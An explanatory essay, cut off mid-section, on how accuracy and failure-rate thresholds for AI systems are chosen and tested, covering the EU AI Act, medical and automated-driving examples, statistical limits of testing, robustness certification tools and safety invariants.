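The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that a provider has to make to determine what counts as appropriate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each builds a judgement about acceptable harm into a technical procedure.

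One app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles claimed 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in every 1,000 had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also score 99.8%, and it would miss every case. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary referral. The program's recall, the share of actual melanomas it finds, would be zero. A program that referred everybody would have perfect recall, but its precision, the share of referred patients who have melanoma, would be only 0.2%.

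A provider could instead treat each missed cancer as equivalent to, say, 50 needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that anyone who uses such a ratio assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists reject that assumption.

Providers that report several metrics often combine them into one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). Compare two programs that each examine 1,000 melanomas among many harmless moles:

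| | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Melanomas missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95% | 80% | 0.87 | 200 | 42 |
| Program B | 80% | 95% | 0.87 | 50 | 238 |

Both programs have the same F1 score, although program A misses four times as many cancers. A more general version of the score has a parameter, β, that shifts the weight towards recall. With β = 2, the programs score 0.83 and 0.92. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, so it is hard to choose a value that reflects a provider's priorities, and even harder for an auditor to infer those priorities from the value. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids the problem, because the provider then has to set a threshold for each, and an auditor can see its priorities from how strict each threshold is.

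Test data can hide a failure even when the metric is sound. Take a pedestrian detector, weaker than the one in the emergency brake, that finds 99% of pedestrians overall, with a tenth of the encounters at night:

| | Encounters | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Night | 1,000 | 80 | 92% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

The system is 36 times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night as during the day. Eliminating every daytime miss would raise the average detection rate to 99.2% without making anyone safer at night.

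FAA guidance bars this kind of averaging for aircraft. If a failure can occur only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, the designer has to meet the limit in those phases and may not spread the risk over the whole flight. The equivalent for the detector would be a separate threshold for night. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to document a system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used.

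There is soon too little data to test each group against its own threshold, though. A melanoma test set divided by two sexes, six skin types and five age bands has 60 groups, so 600 melanomas would give an average of ten per group, and some groups might have none. Developers often compromise by matching the population on each property separately. The test set then has the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned patients, but it may contain hardly any dark-skinned women, and a failure in that group would then go unnoticed. When a data set has several pictures of each patient, developers also have to decide whether to keep all of one patient's pictures together in either the training set or the test set. Doing so gives a better estimate of performance on new patients but makes the groups harder to balance.

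The threshold comes last and depends on all the earlier decisions, as well as on what the software replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. Software that takes over the dermatologists' checks should outperform dermatologists, but software that only adds to the general practitioner's visit could be less accurate and still do good. The provider must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. If the measured recall is 95%, with a plausible range of 91% to 98%, the estimate meets a threshold of 93% but the bottom of the range does not.

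### Compared with what?

Under the EU rules for automated vehicles, a manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria by considering accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. Each of these could lead to a different number.

Accident data can provide an absolute limit, such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Outsiders can compare this limit with later events, and it does not change when a competitor improves. However, it depends heavily on which data are chosen. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry, contains reference rates for city buses and coaches that are roughly 7 to 22 times its rates for all types of vehicles. A manufacturer of driverless shuttles could therefore gain far more by choosing a favourable comparison group than by improving its engineering. The European Transport Safety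 Council (ETSC) raised a related objection in its comments on the draft EU rules, asking for recent data from the area and service in question. A limit based on decades-old national averages, it argued, could allow automated valet parking to be more dangerous than parking is now.

Parity with a human is easier to explain to the public, and the United Nations has chosen it for automated driving. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the regulation in June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules, lists it as Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will bind every party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out. Automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The human in this comparison is also assumed to be careful, and manufacturers make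 the comparison through a safety case, as the law firm Covington explained in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A careful driver is not drunk, texting or asleep, so this standard is stricter than matching the average driver. But crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody separately records the hours driven by careful ones. The UN has set the principle, but proposed guidance on the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would largely leave the number to manufacturers. The guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it, allowing for national differences. They could model a reference driver, specify the behaviour expected in given situations, or combine the two, and the guidance would not favour any approach.

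The state of the technology can lead to much stricter limits than human parity. The EU regulation includes a rule for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that cut into the path of an automated vehicle. The vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds a certain value, provided the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For most vehicles, the values follow from this formula:

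time = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is the 0.1 seconds the brakes take to start, and τ is the 0.3 seconds they take to reach full force. At 50 km/h the result is 1.41 seconds. The emergency brake's invariant, full braking 1.5 seconds before impact, would meet this with a margin of less than 0.1 seconds.

In the same annex, the European Commission assumes that other drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. With 1.5 in place of 0.1, the formula gives 2.81 seconds. The rule therefore requires an automated vehicle to avoid collisions that a driver with that reaction time could not avoid by braking. An outsider can also check this kind of requirement on a test track, whereas a rate of deaths per hour is much harder to check there.

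A limit tied to the best available technology has drawbacks. It changes as products improve, which is hard to reconcile with fixing the limit before testing, and a regulator can apply it only if competitors measure their products in comparable ways. It can also keep a useful product off the road. If attentive drivers failed to stop in 1 of 5,000 encounters and the best brake on the market missed 1 in 40,000, a brake that missed 1 in 10,000 would do better than the drivers but still fail the test.

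A sensible declaration for the brake would combine two of these standards by setting an absolute limit on harm and requiring separate scores for night and rain that are at least as good as a careful driver's. The state of the technology could guide periodic revisions of both.

### Who should fix the number

Levy and Perl argue that a public authority should fix the acceptable failure rate, and the domain to which it applies, before any technical test. They compare this with a speed limit. A society that sets the limit at 50 km/h accepts the accidents that still happen at that speed in exchange for mobility. Engineers cannot calculate whether that trade is acceptable. Someone makes this judgement for every AI system anyway, often a developer who picks a training objective or a cut-off without recording why. If an authority publishes the number first, the people affected can contest it, and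 the later test has a definite pass or fail.

The case is particularly strong for the emergency brake, because pedestrians bear the risk without having bought the car, while the provider saves money if the limit is lax. Yet providers make most of these choices today. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards being prepared for the AI Act to deal mainly with procedure and leave the value judgements to providers, subject to later review by enforcement agencies. The EU's March 2026 amendment made an exception for automated valet parking, where the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria of the tests.

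Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that the choices are value judgements, but they think prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work across uses as different as medicine and policing. They put more weight on documentation, open disagreement and auditors with the expertise to question a provider's reasons. Levy and Perl want a number for each context of use, not one for all AI, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The two sides still disagree about whether an authority knows enough to choose that number. The procedure for American reactors offers a workable compromise, in which the applicant proposes the limits but the regulator has the final say.

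A certified number could also protect the provider more than the public. Levy and Perl suggest that courts might treat a certified failure rate as a benchmark. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family might then be told that the death fell within the approved rate, even if the provider could have prevented the crash cheaply. Certification against a rate should therefore not excuse a provider from fixing failures it knows about.

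Sceptics can fairly object that many of these numbers are falsely precise. Levy and Perl's case study on an emergency brake is an example. It takes its threshold of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour from aviation, where the figure was derived from aircraft accidents and an assumed count of aircraft failures. But the test estimates the probability that a disturbance such as glare makes the network misread an image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, 10⁻⁹ per image would come to about 10⁻⁴ per hour. The case study sets out a procedure but gives no measured failure rate for a real brake. Whether any test could confirm so small a rate is a separate problem.

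Their method of dividing up the risk is useful but also sensitive to guesses. The regulator sets a budget, and the developer adds up the failure rate in each condition multiplied by how common the condition is. With a budget of 1 miss in 10,000, an illustrative split might be:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Permitted misses | Contribution per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.47 |
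| Glare | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 1 in 500 | 0.20 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.92 |

If 2% of encounters turn out to involve a scratched lens, the total rises to about 1.1 and the brake exceeds its limit, as it did when scooter riders became more common. The budget also allows a miss rate of 1 in 500 for anyone who meets a car with a scratched lens, so it needs a limit for each condition as well as for the total.

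Aviation regulators have long faced this objection, and they concede much of it. The FAA says data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, so it uses the phrase "on the order of" and asks designers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also declines to use numbers where it has no basis for them. It does not consider flight crew errors feasible to quantify. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations, because too many factors affect an evacuation to calculate a probability.

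A rough number can suggest more precision than it has, but it is still useful if people treat it as rough, because evidence can contradict it. If a fleet really caused 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would have only about a 1.4% chance of three or more separate fatal crashes in its first 5 million hours, so three such crashes would be a strong reason to doubt the claim. No comparable evidence can contradict a claim that accuracy is "appropriate". If the provider can't justify even the order of magnitude, the certifier should require a design feature, such as a second sensor of a different kind, instead of a number.

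### Trigger thresholds for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has too many uses for anyone to set a failure rate for each. Regulators and companies therefore rely more on triggers. Under the AI Act, extra duties for models with "systemic risk" begin above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, according to Levy and Perl's April 2026 survey of the rules. The duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

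Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer can calculate this figure before training begins, and an auditor can check it against computing records. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. The larger model is not necessarily more dangerous, and better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate models below it.

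Capability thresholds relate more directly to harm than compute thresholds do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that name dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model approaches or reaches them. Applying these thresholds requires elaborate tests and considerable judgement about what counts as serious help. The company generally writes the threshold, decides whether its model has crossed it, and can revise the wording. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ compute threshold, but only through a formal legal act to which the European Parliament and the member states can object.

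## Can testing show that a threshold is met?

Testers can check that an emergency brake misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters by running a large number of encounters and counting the misses. This works for moderate limits, but the strictest ones, such as aviation's one in a billion, require so many trials that testing alone cannot confirm them.

### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a system fails with probability δ on each trial. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − δ)ⁿ. A certifier wants a system that is worse than its limit to pass by luck with a probability of at most α. Setting (1 − δ)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives:

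n = ln α / ln(1 − δ) ≈ ln(1/α) / δ

The approximation holds because ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ when δ is small. The confidence level is 1 − α, and ln(1/α) is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

| Permitted failure probability | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
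| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Here, 99% confidence means that a system worse than its limit would pass at most 1 test in 100. The probability that a system that passed is within its limit also depends on how many bad systems providers submit, so it may not be 99%.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many good systems. A brake that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of getting through 46,000 encounters without a miss. If the test instead runs for 201,000 encounters and permits up to ten misses, the certifier has the same 99% protection against passing a brake that exceeds the permitted rate, and the better brake passes more than half the time. But the provider has to fix the number of permitted misses in advance. If it can extend the test after every miss until the total looks acceptable, the stated confidence no longer applies.

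The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real use and that the system stays the same throughout. Frames from the same video are not independent, so 46,000 frames from a few dozen videos do not count as 46,000 trials. Staged encounters with dummies on a test track are quick to run, but they do not represent real traffic. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path once in 100 hours of town driving, 46,000 real encounters take 4.6 million hours, or more than five years for 100 cars driving day and night. If the provider retrains the network during that time, then strictly the count has to start again. The detector's output does not show which pedestrians it missed, so someone also has to find those misses by other means.

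### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see flight software fail. If the limit is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, software that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

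Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

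Testing is more practical for software that receives few inputs in service and runs quickly in a laboratory. By the same calculation, a program with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli exclude such programs because they are not real-time control systems, but software that reads stored medical images is similar in both respects. The error limits for such software are also usually much looser. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses at most 5% of melanomas, testers must run it on 59 melanomas and find that it misses none. Repeating that for 60 groups of patients takes 3,540 melanomas, which would be hard but possible to collect.

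Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about very high reliability in 1993. They showed that if engineers know nothing about a system beforehand and treat all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of the system surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of getting through the next thousand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

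For cars, the best-known calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation. They took the rates for American drivers in 2013 and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat them, with 95% confidence throughout:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
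|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test driving them before sale.

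Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, and their successors at Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025. At the 2013 rates for human drivers, 100 million miles would bring 77 reported injuries and about one death. That distance is enough to show that a fleet has halved the injury rate, which takes about 16 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, but not that it has halved the death rate, which takes 1.1 billion. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 34% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. The comparison also has to use human drivers on the same streets, and it averages over every software version the fleet has run.

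### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl nevertheless propose a certificate based on sampling. They want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability δ and an input domain, which they call ε. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The tools need only the network's inputs and outputs, so a third party could repeat the test without seeing the weights and confirm or contradict the certificate.

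RoMA measures how a network responds to small random disturbances of one input. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the following steps:

1. Take one image and make, say, 1,000 copies, altering each at random by no more than a set amount.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label for each copy.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and test again. If the scores still do not fit, report that the method has failed.
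4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label would exceed a chosen confidence, such as 60%.

In one of their examples, the wrong-label scores averaged 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 60% line is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 4% of altered copies should cross it. The method is appealing because it can estimate the rate of very rare failures without observing any, by extending the curve beyond the data.

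gRoMA extends this from one image to a category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, took 100 images from each of ten categories, such as ships and cats, ran RoMA on each image the network classified correctly, and averaged the scores. They limited the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values in a range of width R, the inequality states that the average exceeds its true value by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²/R²).

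Levy and Perl's case study on an emergency brake reports no measured results. In it, the developer collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, simulates glare, a scratched lens and electronic sensor noise, and runs RoMA on each image. gRoMA combines the results into an upper bound, which the developer compares with the limit of 10⁻⁹. If the brake fails the test, the developer can see which disturbance caused the failure and retrain the network to handle it.

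### How far the evidence for the tools goes

The assumption that the scores are normally distributed is a strong one. Levy and Katz tested a network on 10,000 small photographs and found that, before the transformation, the scores were normal for fewer than 13% of them. With the transformation, the tool returned an answer in 82% of runs in one experiment and about 90% in another. A certifier would need to know how the network behaves on the images for which the tool has no answer, since the network may behave worst on those.

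When the scores do not fit a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest that the developer either test every possible input, which is feasible only for small domains, or narrow the domain until the scores do fit. Narrowing is risky for certification because the domain is then chosen to suit the statistics. Pedestrians will still appear in the excluded conditions, so the brake would have to recognise those conditions and switch off.

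The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared it with an algorithm called Exact Count. Exact Count keeps dividing the space of inputs until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe parts. The two methods' results differed by at most one percentage point. Levy and Perl cite this as confirmation that RoMA is accurate enough for safety-critical uses.

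However, Exact Count finished on only six small artificial networks, whose true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%. It ran out of time after 24 hours on all five aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the comparison, so RoMA's accuracy on those is unknown. RoMA underestimated the failure rate on four of the six artificial networks, including the two where its errors were largest. For one network, it estimated a failure rate of 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%, which is a good approximation but not the upper bound a certifier needs.

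The same study includes a more encouraging result for language. The researchers introduced typing errors into film-review sentences and measured how often a small language model still classified the sentiment correctly. RoMA's estimate of 94.44% was close to the 94.61% they obtained by trying every single-letter replacement, even though the scores were not normally distributed. Levy and Perl accept that the method gives no formal guarantee in such cases.

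An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. A limit of 10⁻⁹ is also about six standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples is usually little more than three away. The certificate would therefore depend on the shape of the curve in a region without data. Suppose 1 disturbance in 100,000 triggers a separate fault, such as a glare pattern that makes the system miss a pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and its scores could still look normally distributed. The true failure rate would be 10,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

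Hoeffding's inequality requires too many samples to make testing for a limit of 10⁻⁹ practical. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use it to calculate the number in advance for 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. For values between 0 and 1, it is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take a computer processing a million images a second about 73,000 years. The number is so large because the inequality covers the most variable data possible. A test with no failures would require only 4.6 billion samples. For the brake's limit of 1 in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality with a margin as large as the limit requires 230 million samples, compared with 46,000 failure-free encounters.

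The gRoMA experiment used a margin of five percentage points. The category scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, which implies failure rates below half a percent, so the margin was at least ten times the failure rates. The reported chance of error was below 0.16% for every category, but the calculation assumed that the scores fell within five standard deviations of their average. If the scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the inequality would only guarantee that the chance of overestimating a category's score by five points or more was at most 61%.

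gRoMA also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because it skips every image that the network gets wrong before anyone disturbs it. The network in the experiment misclassified 6.3% of its standard test images, yet every category scored above 99.5%. For the brake, this means that a pedestrian whom the detector never recognised would not count against the certificate. The highest score went to the airplane category, for which the researchers had chosen pictures of a single type of airliner.

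Certifiers should also check the units and symbols. RoMA's results are per image, while aviation's limit is per hour. For a system that fails if it gets any input wrong, Butler and Finelli convert the limit by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of inputs. At ten inputs a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The symbols also vary in meaning. δ is the permitted failure probability in Levy and Perl's proposal, a confidence cut-off of 60% in RoMA and a change in confidence of 7 points in gRoMA. ε is a small change to an image in RoMA and gRoMA but an operating domain in the proposal, so testing small random changes to a daylight photograph does not show how the system performs at dusk.

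The published evidence does not support using these tools to certify a rate of one failure in a billion, but they are still useful for comparisons. Levy and Katz found that random disturbances caused confident errors in 2.9% of cases for cats and 0.6% for trucks, and an error of one percentage point would not reverse that difference. A developer could compare two versions of a detector in the same way, or find out whether glare is a bigger problem than a scratched lens.

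### Splitting the budget

Dividing a risk budget among conditions, as Levy and Perl propose, helps testers decide where to concentrate, but it does not reduce the total evidence needed. Under the illustrative budget given earlier, the brake may miss 1 pedestrian in 20,000 in ordinary conditions, 1 in 2,000 in glare and 1 in 500 with a scratched lens. To show with 99% confidence that the brake meets each limit, testers need about 92,000, 9,200 and 2,300 encounters without a miss. The total of about 103,500 is more than twice the 46,000 needed for a single overall limit.

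Splitting the limit by condition lets testers create rare conditions deliberately. If 1% of encounters involve a scratched lens, collecting 2,300 such encounters in normal traffic would take 230,000 encounters in total, but testers could fit scratched lenses to their cars instead. They still need separate evidence of how common each condition is. For a limit of one in a billion, splitting helps only with the rare conditions. Ordinary conditions make up nearly all of the exposure, so their limit stays close to one in a billion.

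### Redundant channels

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed by much more, but this depends on the components failing independently. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and fail independently, both miss the same one only once in 100 million encounters. Testers could then check each detector with 46,000 encounters and multiply the two miss rates. But if the second detector also misses just 1% of the pedestrians the first one misses, both fail together about once in a million encounters, which is 100 times as often.

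*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption on conventional software. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

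Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. In one pair from different universities, one program failed on 323 inputs and the other failed on all of them too, so it would have been no help as a backup on those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together in about 0.3 cases.

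Some of these shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

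In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of multi-version programming of misrepresenting their work. They had limited their conclusion to the one application and said that redundancy might still help, though less than the independence calculation predicts. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding.

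Testing can't easily justify the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might conclude that the failures were independent. To confirm the joint failure rate directly, they would need as much testing as for a single program with the same target rate.

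Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have cut the cost of writing them. Independent failures are even less plausible for versions written by a single model, which share its training, than for versions written by students at two universities. The same applies to two pedestrian detectors trained on one set of images. A camera and a radar have less in common, but the certifier still needs data on how often both miss the same person.

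### Evidence from before the test

Developers analyse hazards and test components before they begin test-driving a car. Bayesian statistics can combine that earlier evidence with the results of driving. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued for this approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025) and described revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues. They asked how much driving adds to the confidence that people could justify beforehand, which they considered more realistic than starting from the mileage alone. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the final confidence depended heavily on the initial confidence.

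A simplified example shows why. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails dangerously only once in a billion hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. The table gives their confidence that there is no flaw after a period without failures:

| If the flaw would cause a failure once in | Before testing | After 1 million hours | After 5 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
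| 1 million hours | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 100 million hours | 90% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Five million hours of testing almost rule out the more dangerous flaw but provide very little evidence about the rarer one, which would still make the system ten times worse than claimed. Confidence that the rarer flaw is absent has to come from other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about a simple guard. The provider also has an incentive to begin with an optimistic figure, so a certifier should ask what evidence supports the initial 90% and recalculate the result with a lower figure.

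### Learning from a limited release

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also want regulations with scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change as evidence accumulates. Under such a scheme, a regulator could admit a small fleet and let it grow only while its record stays within a declared trigger threshold.

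By this calculation, a small fleet can still take years to show that it meets a threshold. A fleet of 1,500 driverless shuttles that each run 3,000 hours a year would total 4.5 million hours annually. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would have to run for 30 million hours without a death. That would take nearly seven years, during which the public would bear the risk. If the true rate were ten times the indicative figure, the fleet would kill someone every 2.7 months on average, and the regulator might need several deaths to be sure that something was wrong. Less serious events, such as injuries and hard braking, give an earlier warning, but only if they have the same causes as the deaths.

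Growth should also be gradual. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of complete prior ignorance, a fleet that has had no failures has a 50% chance of staying failure-free while it doubles its total hours. The chance falls to 9% if it runs for another ten times its past hours.

Software updates make the problem worse. If the provider updates the shuttles every eight weeks, each version runs for only about 690,000 hours. A clean record over that period supports a limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which is more than 40 times the indicative figure. To count hours from earlier versions, the provider has to show that the update did not make the system more dangerous. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Their test is automated, so repeating it would take fairly little work, but it would measure only how the new version responds to the chosen disturbances.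 The certifier would still need evidence about everything else the update might have changed.

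## Invariants: what a system must never do

An invariant is a condition that must hold without exception. A limit on the failure rate is weaker, because an emergency brake can meet a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters and still hit people. To define an invariant exactly, engineers describe the system and its surroundings at one moment as a state, such as the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, and specify which states are safe. The invariant holds if the system, once inside this safe set, never leaves it. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a safe system as one that keeps its safe set forward invariant.

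The brake's invariant fits this definition. Its safe states are those in which either no reported pedestrian is less than 1.5 seconds from impact or the software is commanding full braking. But software runs in cycles, so the command always comes shortly after the report, and the brake would violate this invariant even when it responded correctly. The provider therefore has to state the permitted delay, such as one cycle of 10 milliseconds.

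Unlike a failure rate, an invariant can be refuted by a single violation but not confirmed by any number of successful trials, so support has to come from a proof. A proof also covers rare states as fully as common ones. The miss rate rose when scooter riders became more common, but a true invariant holds however traffic changes, as long as its assumptions remain true.

A system can satisfy an invariant without being useful. For example, a car that never leaves its garage will never hit the car ahead. A provider therefore has to declare a performance threshold alongside the invariant. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety (bad things do not happen) and what is now called liveness (good things eventually happen) to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who drew it in 1977.

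### Staying inside a safe set

Ames and colleagues use a function h to describe a safe set. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car following another, h could be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds a required minimum. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set if and only if h is not falling at any point on the edge.

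A car also has a choice of actions, and a controller should start to act before it reaches the edge. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The safety margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls to zero as the margin runs out. If α(h) = 0.5h, a car with 10 metres of margin may lose up to 5 metres a second, a car with 2 metres may lose up to 1 metre a second, and a car with none may not lose any. Earlier versions of the condition did not let h fall anywhere in the set, which would prevent a car from ever closing a gap.

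The condition also helps if a sensor error or a gust of wind pushes the system out of the safe set. At h = −2 metres, the margin must grow by at least 1 metre a second, so the system returns. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) equates safety with forward invariance but notes that, in practice, engineers often also want the system to return to the set if it leaves.

The difficult part is choosing the safe set. For a car, it has to leave out every state from which the brakes cannot prevent a crash, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Requiring only that the gap be greater than zero is therefore not enough. A car that is 1 metre behind another and closing at 10 metres per second would need to brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, which no road car can do.

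### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines a set of invariants for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to driving enough test miles to prove that a car meets their target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

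For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at w. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

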